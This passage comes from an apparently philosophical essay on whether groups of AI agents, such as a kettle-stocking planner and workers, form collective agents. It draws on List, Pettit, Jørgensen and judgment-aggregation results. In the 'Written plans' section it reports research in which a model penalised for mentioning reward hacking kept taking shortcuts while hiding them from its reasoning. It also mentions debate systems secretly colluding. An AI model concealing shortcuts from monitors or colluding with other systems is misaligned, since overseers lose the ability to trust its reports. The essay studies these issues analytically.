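List distinguishes between causing an agent and constituting one. People constitute a company, because its attitudes and actions depend on theirs. They usually only cause an AI system, by designing it and putting it into operation. List compares the designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. By the same reasoning, designing a system doesn't make its goals the designer's. List applies this only to systems with enough autonomy, and he excludes remotely piloted drones.

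On this view, the stock-keeping collective is more separate from its owner than a company is from its staff. The planner and workers make up the collective, while the owner only helped to cause it. But the comparison with parents is a better guide to who caused a goal than to who can change it, because the owner can change the collective's goals by editing a file and parents can't change an adult daughter's ambitions that way.

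Organisations with a charter are more like the shop. Pettit notes that people establish companies, churches and clubs to act for certain purposes, fixed or fluid, and give them procedures for deciding how to advance those purposes. Suppose a charity's charter commits it to running lifeboats, and its founders died a century ago. Its trustees can choose the boats and the stations, but they may have no power to change its purpose. The charity clearly aims to rescue people at sea, even though nobody now in it chose that aim.

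Pettit doesn't require a group's members to make its aim their own, so it need not matter if the trustees and crews have done this and the planner and workers cannot. Members must knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, but they can do so unwillingly, like workers who take a job because the alternative is starvation. A company can pursue profit even if everyone in it is only there for the wages. If a charter can give such a company its goal, it's hard to see why the owner's levels couldn't give the collective its goal.

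### When the owner falls silent

It does matter whether someone gives the collective an objective once or steers each step. To tell which is happening, we can ask what the collective would do if that person stopped giving instructions.

Suppose the owner sets the levels in January and then goes to sea for a month. The stock-keepers carry on, ordering more kettles when stock drops to 35 and finding a new supplier when one goes bankrupt. They would carry on even if she decided at sea to stop selling kettles and couldn't tell them. The collective would then be pursuing a goal that nobody else had, so the goal could hardly belong to her instead of the collective. The stock-keepers would do less well with anything she hadn't provided for. For instance, they might never restock a new line of toasters that had no levels.

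Now suppose that she sends every instruction herself, asking one supplier for a price and ordering 60 kettles from another. When her messages stop, the orders stop too. The first worker might still record the falling count, so the collective could have beliefs about kettles, but an empty shelf would not lead it to order more. At most, the collective has the goal of carrying out whatever instruction arrives. The goal of keeping kettles in stock is the owner's, and the four systems are her instruments, much like Peacocke's body when the radio goes dead.

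Many real arrangements fall between these two. If the owner must approve each order, the shelf also stays empty when she doesn't respond, but the planner will have drafted the order. It may also send her reminders, or do something that needs no approval, such as moving kettles from another warehouse. A system with a goal acts this way when the goal is blocked, whereas a steered system just waits. Or the owner might set new targets every Monday. If she missed a week, the collective would still have the goal only if it kept to the old targets instead of doing nothing.

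### How firmly language models keep a goal

The stock-keepers would get through the month only if their models kept pursuing the levels with nobody there to correct them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use their abilities for a goal they have been given. Their score compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve:

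goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

One task was to build the tallest tower from two blocks. If random choices gave an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 19 cm, and the model built a tower of 18 cm, its score would be 0.75. A model with poor abilities can therefore score 1 by using them fully. To estimate what full use would achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested each model separately on parts of the task, such as judging the height of one block from several inexact measurements.

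In spring 2025, most models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, but didn't. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. A worker in the shop might likewise be able to compare five suppliers but check only one.

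A low score doesn't have to mean weak motivation. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and that such a goal could compete with the one in the prompt.

Models can also be drawn to things that nobody asked them to pursue. In one of Arghal and colleagues' grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door on its way to the goal square, and it always succeeded. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third grid, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, and the model collected it 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

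Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied how goals weaken over time by having models manage a simulated investment fund, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising emissions. News articles and emails from stakeholders pushed for the other goal but never told the model to change. When the prompt stated the profit goal plainly, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the emissions goal, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the model to pursue only its own goal and ignore the other reduced drift considerably. The best performer, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting over more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

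Newer models mostly resist this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models the profit goal and found that all except the older GPT-4o-mini held to it for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. But many did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from that goal and were shown the record of its decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reason before they act did better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

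Some of the drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini kept to the goal reliably only when the prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including money already in stocks. A second simulation, in which models set the order of the queue in an emergency room, suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting. The tests predate the current generation of models, which may resist drift better.

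A shared memory can easily contain a record of this kind. If the third worker overfilled the shelves for a month, its replacement might read the old orders and do the same, even though the maximum of 120 was still on file. By the test for motivation, 120 would no longer be the collective's maximum, because going over it would prompt no correction. The collective would then have a different goal from the one the owner assigned. The collective would also lack internal robustness, since replacing a worker should not change what it pursues.

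Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed the goal to minimising emissions by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). They sent no message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Claude that reasons first usually did. The models that failed may have missed the new instruction, or they may have given more weight to their earlier actions. Either way, whoever assigns a goal to such a model cannot count on changing it by editing the instruction. If the owner lowered the minimum for kettles to 20, a planner with a long record of restocking at 40 might go on doing so.

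Sometimes two people assign conflicting goals. In another test, the system prompt called for profit and a user message right after it called for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always followed the user. How often a model followed the system prompt here was a poor predictor of whether it resisted drift, since Qwen3-235B ranked third on this test but drifted in several others. So if the shop's owner asks for at least 40 kettles and her business partner writes "no more kettles" in the shared memory, the goal the collective ends up with may depend on which models it contains.

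## How beliefs and goals must lead to action

A collective could believe that it has 12 kettles, have the goal of keeping at least 40, and still order nothing because no part of it compares the two numbers. Such a collective fails the processing condition. For Pettit, a system has epistemic rationality if it reliably forms beliefs that fit its surroundings, and practical rationality if it reliably acts on its beliefs to fulfil its desires.

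An engineer can design a single robot so that its beliefs and goals lead to action. In a group, one member may know the facts while another decides and a third acts, so the group needs some way to connect the knowledge, the decision and the action.

### What the rescuers on the beach lack

Pettit uses the human chain at the beach to show what this connection involves. The strangers all want to save the child, none of them can or will do it alone, and the chain is the one plan obvious to everybody. Each can also count on enough others to join in.

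For a few minutes, we can ascribe to the group the belief that the child is in danger and the desire to save the child, and its action follows from both. But Pettit thinks we can't tell from the group's organisation what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been out hiking and had seen the child on a crumbling cliff edge. He thinks the organisation doesn't even give us a reason to believe there is an answer. We could only guess what plan such helpful individuals might think of.

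The rescuers lack purposive flexibility because they have a plan for one situation but not what Pettit calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans". He and List call this higher-level plan an organisational structure, and he compares it to what Peter French, writing about corporations in 1979, called an internal decision structure. A lifeboat crew has such a structure if its members know who raises the alarm, who decides whether to launch, and who takes over when the coxswain is ill. The structure doesn't have to include a planned response to every emergency.

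Pettit expects answers only in situations that a group's organisation equips it to handle, and he accepts that even these answers may be somewhat indeterminate. A lifeboat crew, for example, can be a group agent even if it doesn't know how to rescue a child from a cliff.

The structure also gives the group a settled basis for updating its attitudes, which Pettit calls a kinematics, a term he borrows from decision theory. The group need not survive long enough to use it, provided it would have responded in the right way. This matters for AI collectives because a developer may set up a planner and three workers for a single job and shut them down ten minutes later. Despite its short life, such a team had a plan for making plans, unlike the strangers on the beach, if the planner would have divided up the work again when a worker failed or a file was missing. A team that could only run through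 a fixed sequence of steps had no such plan.

Some of a group's conclusions may not be recorded anywhere. If a group accepts *p* and accepts that if *p* then *q*, Pettit expects it to be disposed to conclude *q*, because its members all share an unspoken belief. The shop's shared memory might contain "kettles: 12" and "minimum: 40" but never "28 kettles short". The planner has to work that out, and if it couldn't, the two entries would not lead to any action.

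A group can meet the processing condition even if its members don't understand what they are part of. Ants and bees behave more or less mechanically, yet Pettit observes that their colonies survive changes in nest sites, food sources and dangers. He asks more of human members because people regard what they do for a group as their own actions, for which others can hold them responsible. An AI worker is somewhere between an ant and an employee, because it follows instructions as a result of its training but can usually explain what they are for.

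### One order of kettles

One cycle in the shop might go like this. On Tuesday morning a warehouse scan shows 38 kettles. The first worker reads the scan and replaces Monday's count in the shared memory with 38. The planner sees that this is below the minimum of 40 and asks the second worker about suppliers. One can deliver in two days and another in six. The planner decides to buy 70 kettles from the faster supplier, which would bring the stock to 108, below the maximum of 120, and writes this plan into the memory. The third worker places the order and adds it to the list of open orders. On Thursday the first worker checks a new scan. If ten kettles have sold since Tuesday, a count of 98 means the delivery has come, and the planner closes the order. A count of 28 means the delivery is late, and the planner has to chase it or buy elsewhere.

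The list of open orders is also part of this cycle. Without it, the planner might see 33 kettles on Wednesday, order another 70, and end up with far more than 120.

Every link in the cycle could break while the shelves stay full, and nobody would notice until a delivery went missing. The first worker might ignore the scan and write down an estimate based on average sales, which happens to be 38. The planner might ignore the entry and plan to order 70 kettles because the forecast is for a cold week. The third worker might order 70 only because the supplier's website fills in that quantity by default. And the planner might close the order on Thursday only because it was due that day.

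In each case, someone who looked only at the orders would conclude that the collective knew it was short of kettles and so bought more. The estimate is a failure of epistemic rationality, because the entry doesn't depend on the evidence. The others are failures of practical rationality, because the action doesn't depend on the belief or the goal. Not every departure from the usual route is a failure, though. A worker that estimates the count only when the scanner is broken shows the flexibility that the condition requires.

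An auditor can find which link is broken by changing one thing at a time, starting with the scans. If the auditor changes the entry to 90 and the planner still orders, the planner isn't using the entry. The auditor can then change the plan to 50 kettles to see whether the third worker buys 70 regardless, and delay a delivery to see whether the planner ever checks.

### Written plans and actual conduct

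Reading the planner's notes would be easier, but what a model writes about its reasons may not match what it does. The planner might write that it is ordering 70 kettles because the count is below the minimum. This seems to state the belief, the goal and the link between them, but the planner may be ordering the kettles for another reason.

For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. (Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means earning a high score without properly doing the task.) The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words to do with shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became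 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who judged by the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was probably taking more.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures and adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist then.

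This evidence concerns a single model. A group's record differs because other members act on it. The planner's note "70 kettles from the faster supplier" causes the third worker to act, so if the note were false, the wrong kettles would arrive. Notes that other members have to follow therefore tend to match what the group does. Nothing similar keeps the reasons in the notes accurate. The planner may write that it chose a supplier for its speed when it chose the first name on the list, and the third worker will place the same order either way.

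The record could also become less reliable if someone penalised what it contained. Suppose the owner marks the planner down whenever it mentions a skipped check in its notes, and the developer trains the planner on her marks. The planner might soon stop mentioning skipped checks, whether or not it still skipped them. An auditor can use the written plan as a hypothesis about why the group acted, but has to test it like the other links. If the group chose a supplier for its speed, it should switch when another supplier becomes faster.

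### Comparing two models of one group

Jørgensen and colleagues turn this idea of changing something and watching what happens into a formal test for collective agency. The test compares a detailed model of the members with a simple model that treats the whole group as one player.

1. Describe the members and their situation as a causal game. This is a diagram of decisions, chance events and utilities (numbers that measure how good an outcome is for an agent), with arrows showing what influences what. Behind each item is a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's policy, which determines what it does given what it observes.
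2. Describe the same situation in a high-level model with the group as a single player. Specify which parts of the detailed model correspond to which parts of the simple one, and how to translate a change in the first into a change in the second.
3. Change something in the detailed model, such as what the members want or how likely an action is to work, and let them adjust. Then make the translated change in the simple model and let its one player adjust. Both models must give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
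4. Check that the single player is an agent. In the main version of the test, this means that its policy is always a best response: given how everything else works, no other policy would bring it a higher expected utility.

The requirement in the third step is

P(τ(V); y) = P(V\*; ω(y))

Here V stands for the outcomes in the detailed model and V\* for those in the simple one, y is the change, and τ and ω translate outcomes and changes. The equation must hold for every change that the translation covers, and also when there is no change. A stronger version also requires every possible change in the simple model to correspond to some change in the detailed one.

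This is a harder test than watching the stock-keepers for a year and predicting their orders, because a model could fit a year of orders by accident and then fail as soon as the main supplier closed.

### An actor and a critic

An actor-critic system shows how a group can meet this condition, because the system pursues a reward that neither of its parts is maximising. Suppose the actor can go left or right, and ends up in either a good state or a bad one. The good state brings a reward 90% of the time, and the bad state 10% of the time. Going left leads to the good state 20% of the time, and going right 70% of the time.

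The critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for left and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for right. The actor follows the higher prediction and goes right, as would a single player that wanted the reward itself. If the rewards of the two states are swapped, an accurate critic predicts 0.74 for left and 0.34 for right, and both the actor and the single player go left. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree whatever the probabilities are, so the system passes even the stronger version of the test.

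The result also solves a puzzle about incentives. An existing method for reading incentives off such diagrams suggested that neither the actor nor the critic had an incentive to influence the state, although the system as a whole clearly seemed to have one. In the high-level model, the critic is no longer a separate player. The remaining player aims to get the reward, so it has an incentive to influence the state.

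The proof assumes that both parts have already settled on their best policies. A critic that was still learning might predict badly, and the system wouldn't yet behave like a single player that wants the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their models describe such settled states and don't naturally cover learning, during which agents' policies may even cycle instead of settling.

### Why a shared goal isn't enough

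Two agents with the same goal can fail the test. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, receives 1 if both choose 0, and receives nothing if their choices differ.

In the shop, the choice could be between an old supplier and a cheaper new one. The second worker negotiates a discount and the third places the order, and the shop saves money only if they deal with the same supplier. If both are using the old one, neither can improve matters by switching alone, so they may keep using it. A single player making both choices would always pick the new supplier. The detailed model therefore has two stable outcomes and the simple model has only one, so the pair fails.

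The pair would pass if each agent assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt to its choice. Jørgensen and colleagues call this first mover rationality. Both would then choose the new supplier, as the single player would. So whether two agents form a collective agent can depend on both what they want and how they reason about each other. A planner that tells both workers which supplier to use would also solve the problem. The strangers on the beach didn't have this problem because only one plan was obvious. With two equally obvious plans, they too might have needed someone to choose.

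### Goals that explain nothing

The definition of an agent in the fourth step has a loophole. Suppose we say a broken printer has a utility of 5 whatever happens. No policy could give it more, so everything it does is a best response and it counts as an agent. Any collective could be made to count as an agent in the same way. Calling the printer an agent in this sense doesn't lead to false predictions, because it doesn't predict anything about what the printer will do.

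Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour, given what it observes, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The printer doesn't qualify because it does the same thing however the rest of the world works. But something that changed its behaviour aimlessly whenever its surroundings changed would count as non-trivial, even though it would only be giving a best response to a constant utility. So we also have to ask whether we can predict anything from the utility function itself.

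The clause lets Jørgensen and colleagues prove that some groups are not agents. If the members' policies never respond to changes in how anything else works, and the high-level model preserves every detail of what the group observes, then the group cannot be a non-trivial agent in that model. Four fixed scripts that kept ordering from a supplier after it stopped delivering would be such a group. Such results might also help with AI safety. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, and the method fails if they secretly pursue a common goal. The theorem is only a first step, since capable models are likely to adapt to one another.

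### Five countries and a thousand voters

Real groups will seldom match a single player exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely some simulated groups came. They invented five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the total for all five. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. A citizen gains from some pollution at home, loses from too much of it, and suffers from the total. The intervention is to lower *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might do.

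In the high-level model each country is a single player with a utility of the same form and its own numbers *A*, *B* and *D*. Its best choice, given the total, is

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

So a country should pollute less when it values pollution less or when total pollution rises. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 new interventions. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would be the same as without the intervention. The table shows the mean absolute error, summed over the five countries.

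| Voting rule | Error with each country as one agent | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges voters for their effect on others, so that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. The country then chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Adding utilities of this form gives a utility of the same form, so we know before running the simulation that each country will behave exactly like a single agent. The error of 0.062 comes from the estimation.

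Median voting, in which the middle vote wins, is more informative because nothing guarantees such a match. Treating each country as an agent still cut the error by 88.6%. Under the random dictator rule, a citizen chosen by lot decides for the country, and treating the country as an agent gave predictions 9.3% worse than the baseline. Part of that error is bad luck that no model could avoid, as the large error of the baseline suggests. Yet each dictator has preferences of just the right form, so the trouble comes from drawing a new one every time. (A fixed dictator would pass easily, which creates a different problem.)

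Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. For simplicity, they assumed that the interventions left the ratio of *D* to *B* unchanged, which they know to be true only for VCG.

### What a pass leaves open

The test is behavioural, which Jørgensen and colleagues call a "black-box" approach. This makes it weaker than List and Pettit's conditions as a realist reads them, since a group can pass without having any state that works as a belief. A simulated country responds to pollution abroad only because its citizens do, and nothing in the model represents that pollution for the country itself. An interpretivist will therefore find a pass much more convincing than a realist like List will.

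The test is stricter than Pettit's in one respect. Pettit's robot is still an agent if it sometimes knocks a bottle off the table, but a test that requires best responses allows no such mistakes. Jørgensen and colleagues allow for definitions that accept nearly best responses, which would suit language models better.

They also suggest using the framework on groups of language models that interact through messages, a shared memory or a shared environment, although they haven't done so. For the stock-keepers, the high-level model would have one player that wants to keep the number of kettles between 40 and 120. We could then slow down a supplier, change the levels or double the sales, and see whether the orders changed as that player's would. If they did, we still wouldn't know whether the count in the shared memory had guided the orders, because the collective could also pass this test if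 the workers ignored the memory and sent each other private messages.

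## How many members' judgments become one set of group attitudes

Each worker in the shop has so far handled a different kind of fact, so no two have answered the same question. In a committee or an expert panel, several members judge the same questions, and the group needs an aggregation procedure, a rule that turns their judgments into its own. Majority voting, the obvious choice, can give the group inconsistent judgments even when each member's judgments are consistent.

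### Three workers vote

Suppose the owner lets the three workers decide by vote whether to buy extra kettles for next month. Workers A, B and C each judge whether demand will rise (*p*), whether the supplier will be late (*q*), and whether both will happen (*p and q*). The shop can cope with either problem alone, so it needs extra kettles only if both happen.

| | *p*: demand will rise | *q*: the supplier will be late | *p and q* |
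|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each worker's judgments are consistent, but the majority judgments together are inconsistent. The group accepts that demand will rise and that the supplier will be late, yet denies that both will happen. This is possible because a different pair of workers forms each majority. A and B accept that demand will rise, A and C accept that the supplier will be late, and B and C deny that both will happen.

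In a court, most judges may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant broke it, while most still vote against liability. Legal scholars were the first to notice this pattern, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, treat it as a general problem, the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members on every question or make sure that its own judgments are consistent, but it can't be certain of doing both. In their most extreme example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though a majority accepts each condition.

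The questions can come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on cutting other spending, its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently decide. An AI collective that stored the results of its votes in shared memory could have the same problem over several weeks.

Combining numerical estimates can also produce inconsistent results. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate output per worker, the number of workers, and GDP, which is the product of the two. Each expert's figures are consistent. The median estimates are €106,000, 26 million workers and €2,900 billion, but the first two multiply to only €2,756 billion. The averages are inconsistent too, because average GDP is about €3,016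 billion, while the other two averages multiply to €3,090 billion. Dietrich and List note that such problems arise, for example, when the inputs of several AI agents are combined.

### Why no voting rule avoids it

A different rule, such as requiring two thirds of the votes, might seem to help. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule accepts any combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
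- **Anonymity.** Members count equally, so the result stays the same if two of them swap all their answers.
- **Systematicity.** The rule treats all propositions alike. The group's judgment on each one depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and in the same way every time.
- **Rational output.** The group accepts every proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the things it accepts.

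The theorem needs at least two members, and the questions must include two basic propositions and their conjunction, with the negations.

The table proves it for three workers. A accepts both *p* and *q*, B accepts only *p*, and C accepts only *q*. So *p* has two supporters (A and B), as do *q* (A and C) and "not both" (B and C). "Not *p*" has one supporter (C), as does "*p* and *q*" (A). The rule treats members equally and propositions alike, so only the number of supporters can matter.

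If two supporters are enough, the group accepts *p*, *q* and "not both", which are inconsistent. If two are not enough, the group doesn't accept *p*, so by completeness it must accept "not *p*", which has a single supporter. One supporter is therefore enough, and the group must also accept "*p* and *q*". But "*p* and *q*" implies *p*, which contradicts "not *p*".

The proof extends to larger groups. Adding one worker who says yes to all three questions and another who says no to all three gives *p*, *q* and "not both" three supporters each, and the same argument applies. Adding only the worker who says yes makes a group of four, in which "*p* and *q*" and "not both" have two supporters each, so the group must accept both or neither.

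Systematicity is the most debatable condition, as List and Pettit admit, since there may be good reasons to treat some questions differently. But dropping only the demand to treat every proposition the same way doesn't remove the problem. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, considers complete descriptions of a situation, such as "demand will rise and the supplier will be on time". Suppose that whether the group accepts such a description depends only on which members accept it. If the group's judgments are always complete and consistent, and can change with the members' views, then one member must dictate them.

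### What the ways out return

A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of the other conditions. (Whether it could live with some inconsistency is a separate question.)

In premise-based voting, the workers vote only on *p* and *q*, and the group infers the rest. The group accepts both premises, concludes that both things will happen, and orders extra kettles, although B and C reject that conclusion. Dietrich proves that a general version of this procedure is possible if the premises are logically independent, as *p* and *q* are. The members also have to agree on which propositions are the premises, but a worker with good records of past shortages might trust its judgment about the combination more than its judgment about either part.

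In conclusion-based voting, the workers vote only on "*p* and *q*". The group rejects it and orders nothing extra. This leaves open whether the group expects higher demand, a late delivery, or neither. If a customer asked whether deliveries would be late, the group would have no answer.

The workers could instead take the questions one at a time and skip any that earlier votes have already settled. If they start with *p* and *q*, the group accepts both. If they start with *p* and "*p* and *q*", the group has to conclude that the supplier will be on time. If they start with *q* and "*p* and *q*", it has to conclude that demand won't rise. A planner with no vote could therefore decide what the group believes by choosing the order of the questions. Dietrich shows that choosing which questions to ask can have the same effect.

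Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, reports Pettit's complaint about taking the questions in a fixed order, which is that the group can never go back and correct an earlier judgment. Pettit prefers a straw vote with a consistency check:

1. The members vote on each question as it comes up.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes.
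3. If it is, they adopt it provisionally.
4. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict.
5. They resolve the conflict by rejecting one or more of those votes.

The three workers would adopt *p* and then *q*. Their vote against "*p* and *q*" would fail the check, and the conflicting set would contain all three results, because any two of them are compatible. After discussion, they could accept the conjunction or give up *p*, *q* or both. If nobody changed their mind, the group would fail as an agent and might have to dissolve. Pettit also allows a committee to run the check, or to list the consistent combinations and let the whole group choose among them.

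*Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) describes another procedure, which picks the consistent set of judgments closest to those of the members. Moen thinks it would give the same result as premise-based voting in a case like this. But if the closest set is the one that requires changing the fewest individual answers, A's, B's and C's judgments tie, because making everyone agree with any one of them takes four changes.

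A group could also give up completeness and accept only propositions that a large enough majority supports. For *k* propositions, the share of supporters must be greater than (*k* − 1)/*k*. Fewer than one member in *k* then rejects any given proposition the group accepts, so at least one member accepts everything the group does. Since that member is consistent, the group is too. With three propositions, the share must be more than two thirds, which means all three workers. They are not unanimous on any of the propositions, so the group has no view on them.

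Discussion might bring the workers' views close enough together for majority voting to work. The workers would have to be able to line up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of members, the one in the middle is then part of every majority, so the group adopts that member's consistent judgments. The three workers in the table can't line up this way, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. But if A persuaded C that demand will rise, A and C would both say yes to every question, and so would the group.

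Finally, the group could stop counting its members equally. If one worker always decides, the group is as consistent as that worker, though it may be hard to see what makes it a group agent. A milder version lets one member decide only when the votes conflict.

| Procedure | *p* | *q* | *p and q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each question | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes |
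| Conclusion-based | open | open | no |
| Straw vote | settled by discussion | settled by discussion | settled by discussion |
| More than two thirds | no view | no view | no view |
| B decides | yes | no | no |

### From the dilemma to a mind of its own

List and Pettit argue in their 2011 book that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes taken as a whole, not issue by issue. Premise-based voting shows why. Suppose C comes to agree with B that demand will rise and the supplier will be on time. A would still vote for "*p* and *q*", and B and C would still vote against it. But only A would now support *q*, so the group would reject the conjunction it accepted before. The workers' views on the conjunction therefore don't settle the group's view of it.

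Knowing every worker's answer to every question isn't enough to know what the collective accepts, because another collective with the same answers but a conclusion-based procedure would reject what this one accepts. List and Pettit conclude that one has to look at the group itself to know its mind, and they take this to support its autonomy. Pettit adds that when votes conflict, a group using a straw vote has to choose which one to give up, because the votes themselves don't determine this.

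This autonomy is modest. The members' judgments and the way the group handles them, including the outcome of any discussion, together determine the group's judgments. Even a short script that counted votes on premises could return a conclusion that most voters reject. So the argument shows that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members, but it doesn't show that the group has any special freedom.

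### Can we know what a group thinks without its rule?

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the mathematics but draws a different conclusion from List and Pettit. The results show that a group's intentions can't all be both rational and determined by a rule from its members' attitudes. List and Pettit assume that the intentions are rational and infer that some aren't determined by such a rule. This inference requires that we can find out what a group intends without relying on a rule, a premise they never defend.

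Flanagan thinks the premise is false. A person can tell us what she intends without our knowing what her neurons are doing. But a group can't speak for itself, and a spokesperson has no direct access to its mind, so we have to work out its intentions by applying a rule, such as majority voting, to the members' attitudes. He concludes that group intentions aren't always fully rational. People say that a court has decided a case when most judges voted for the outcome, even if the reasons most of them accept support the opposite outcome. By that standard, the workers could decide against extra kettles while accepting that demand will rise and the supplier will be late. Flanagan still expects some rationality from groups. For example, they shouldn't prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

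Pettit holds instead that an authorised spokesperson who ascribes a belief to the group gives it that belief rather than reporting one it already had, because the members have agreed to act on what the spokesperson says. We can also infer some of a group's more specific attitudes from its behaviour. A supplier who gets a confirmed order for extra kettles can tell that the shop wants them without knowing how anyone voted. The supplier may still need to know who has the authority to place orders, but that is different from working out the shop's intention from the workers' answers.

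Flanagan has a point about the straw vote, since a vote on which judgment to give up is itself a rule. But holistic dependence is compatible with rules. Premise-based voting is a mechanical rule, and it still commits the group to a conclusion that most of the workers reject. His argument is therefore more damaging to the claim that group attitudes follow no rule than to the claim that they don't follow the members' judgments issue by issue.

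### Workers who vote for a result

Moen objects that all this assumes honest voters. Suppose B and C care only about preventing an unnecessary order. Under premise-based voting, B can vote against *p* even though it believes *p*, and C can do the same with *q*. Only A then votes for either premise, so the group rejects the conjunction, as it would have under conclusion-based voting.

The reverse can happen under conclusion-based voting. If B and C care most about getting the group to accept the premises they believe, they can vote for the conjunction. The group then accepts both premises and the conclusion, as it would have under premise-based voting. In both cases the result depends on what the workers care about, not on the procedure. Moen infers that the group doesn't control its own attitudes and that we should explain them by looking at the individuals. Secret ballots wouldn't solve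 the problem, because a worker who only wants to block the order can never do worse by voting no on both premises.

Strategic voting can also give a group beliefs that none of its members hold. Moen imagines a party whose three members all know that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, so they vote against that premise to keep the party from having a reason to make cuts. The party ends up denying something that every member believes, although the evidence is easy to find, so it does poorly as a system that is supposed to form reliable beliefs.

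In their book, List and Pettit suggest two remedies for dishonest voting. A group can choose a procedure that suits what its members care about, so that nobody gains by lying, or it can build a culture in which members approve of honest voting. Moen replies that the first remedy still lets the members' preferences determine the outcome. The second, he argues, works only if members know one another's real views, want approval, and get it for being honest, which is unlikely when most of them prefer the result of lying. But he accepts that a group of honest voters would control its own attitudes, and that we would have to treat it as an agent.

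Pettit thinks that the members of a group agent "remain ultimately in charge". That answers the worry that group agency must leave the members powerless, but not Moen's complaint that the group adds nothing to the explanation. How serious the complaint is for an AI collective depends on the models. Workers that have no stake in the order would have no reason to misreport their forecasts, and a developer may be able to choose or train such workers. But a developer may also have reasons to choose or train workers that do have a stake, as the example of the bribed worker that always recommends one kettle maker shows.

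### Who adopts the procedure?

Townsend raises a puzzle about how a group could become an agent in this way. The group has to adopt a procedure that keeps its judgments consistent, but if the group itself adopts the procedure, it seems to be an agent already.

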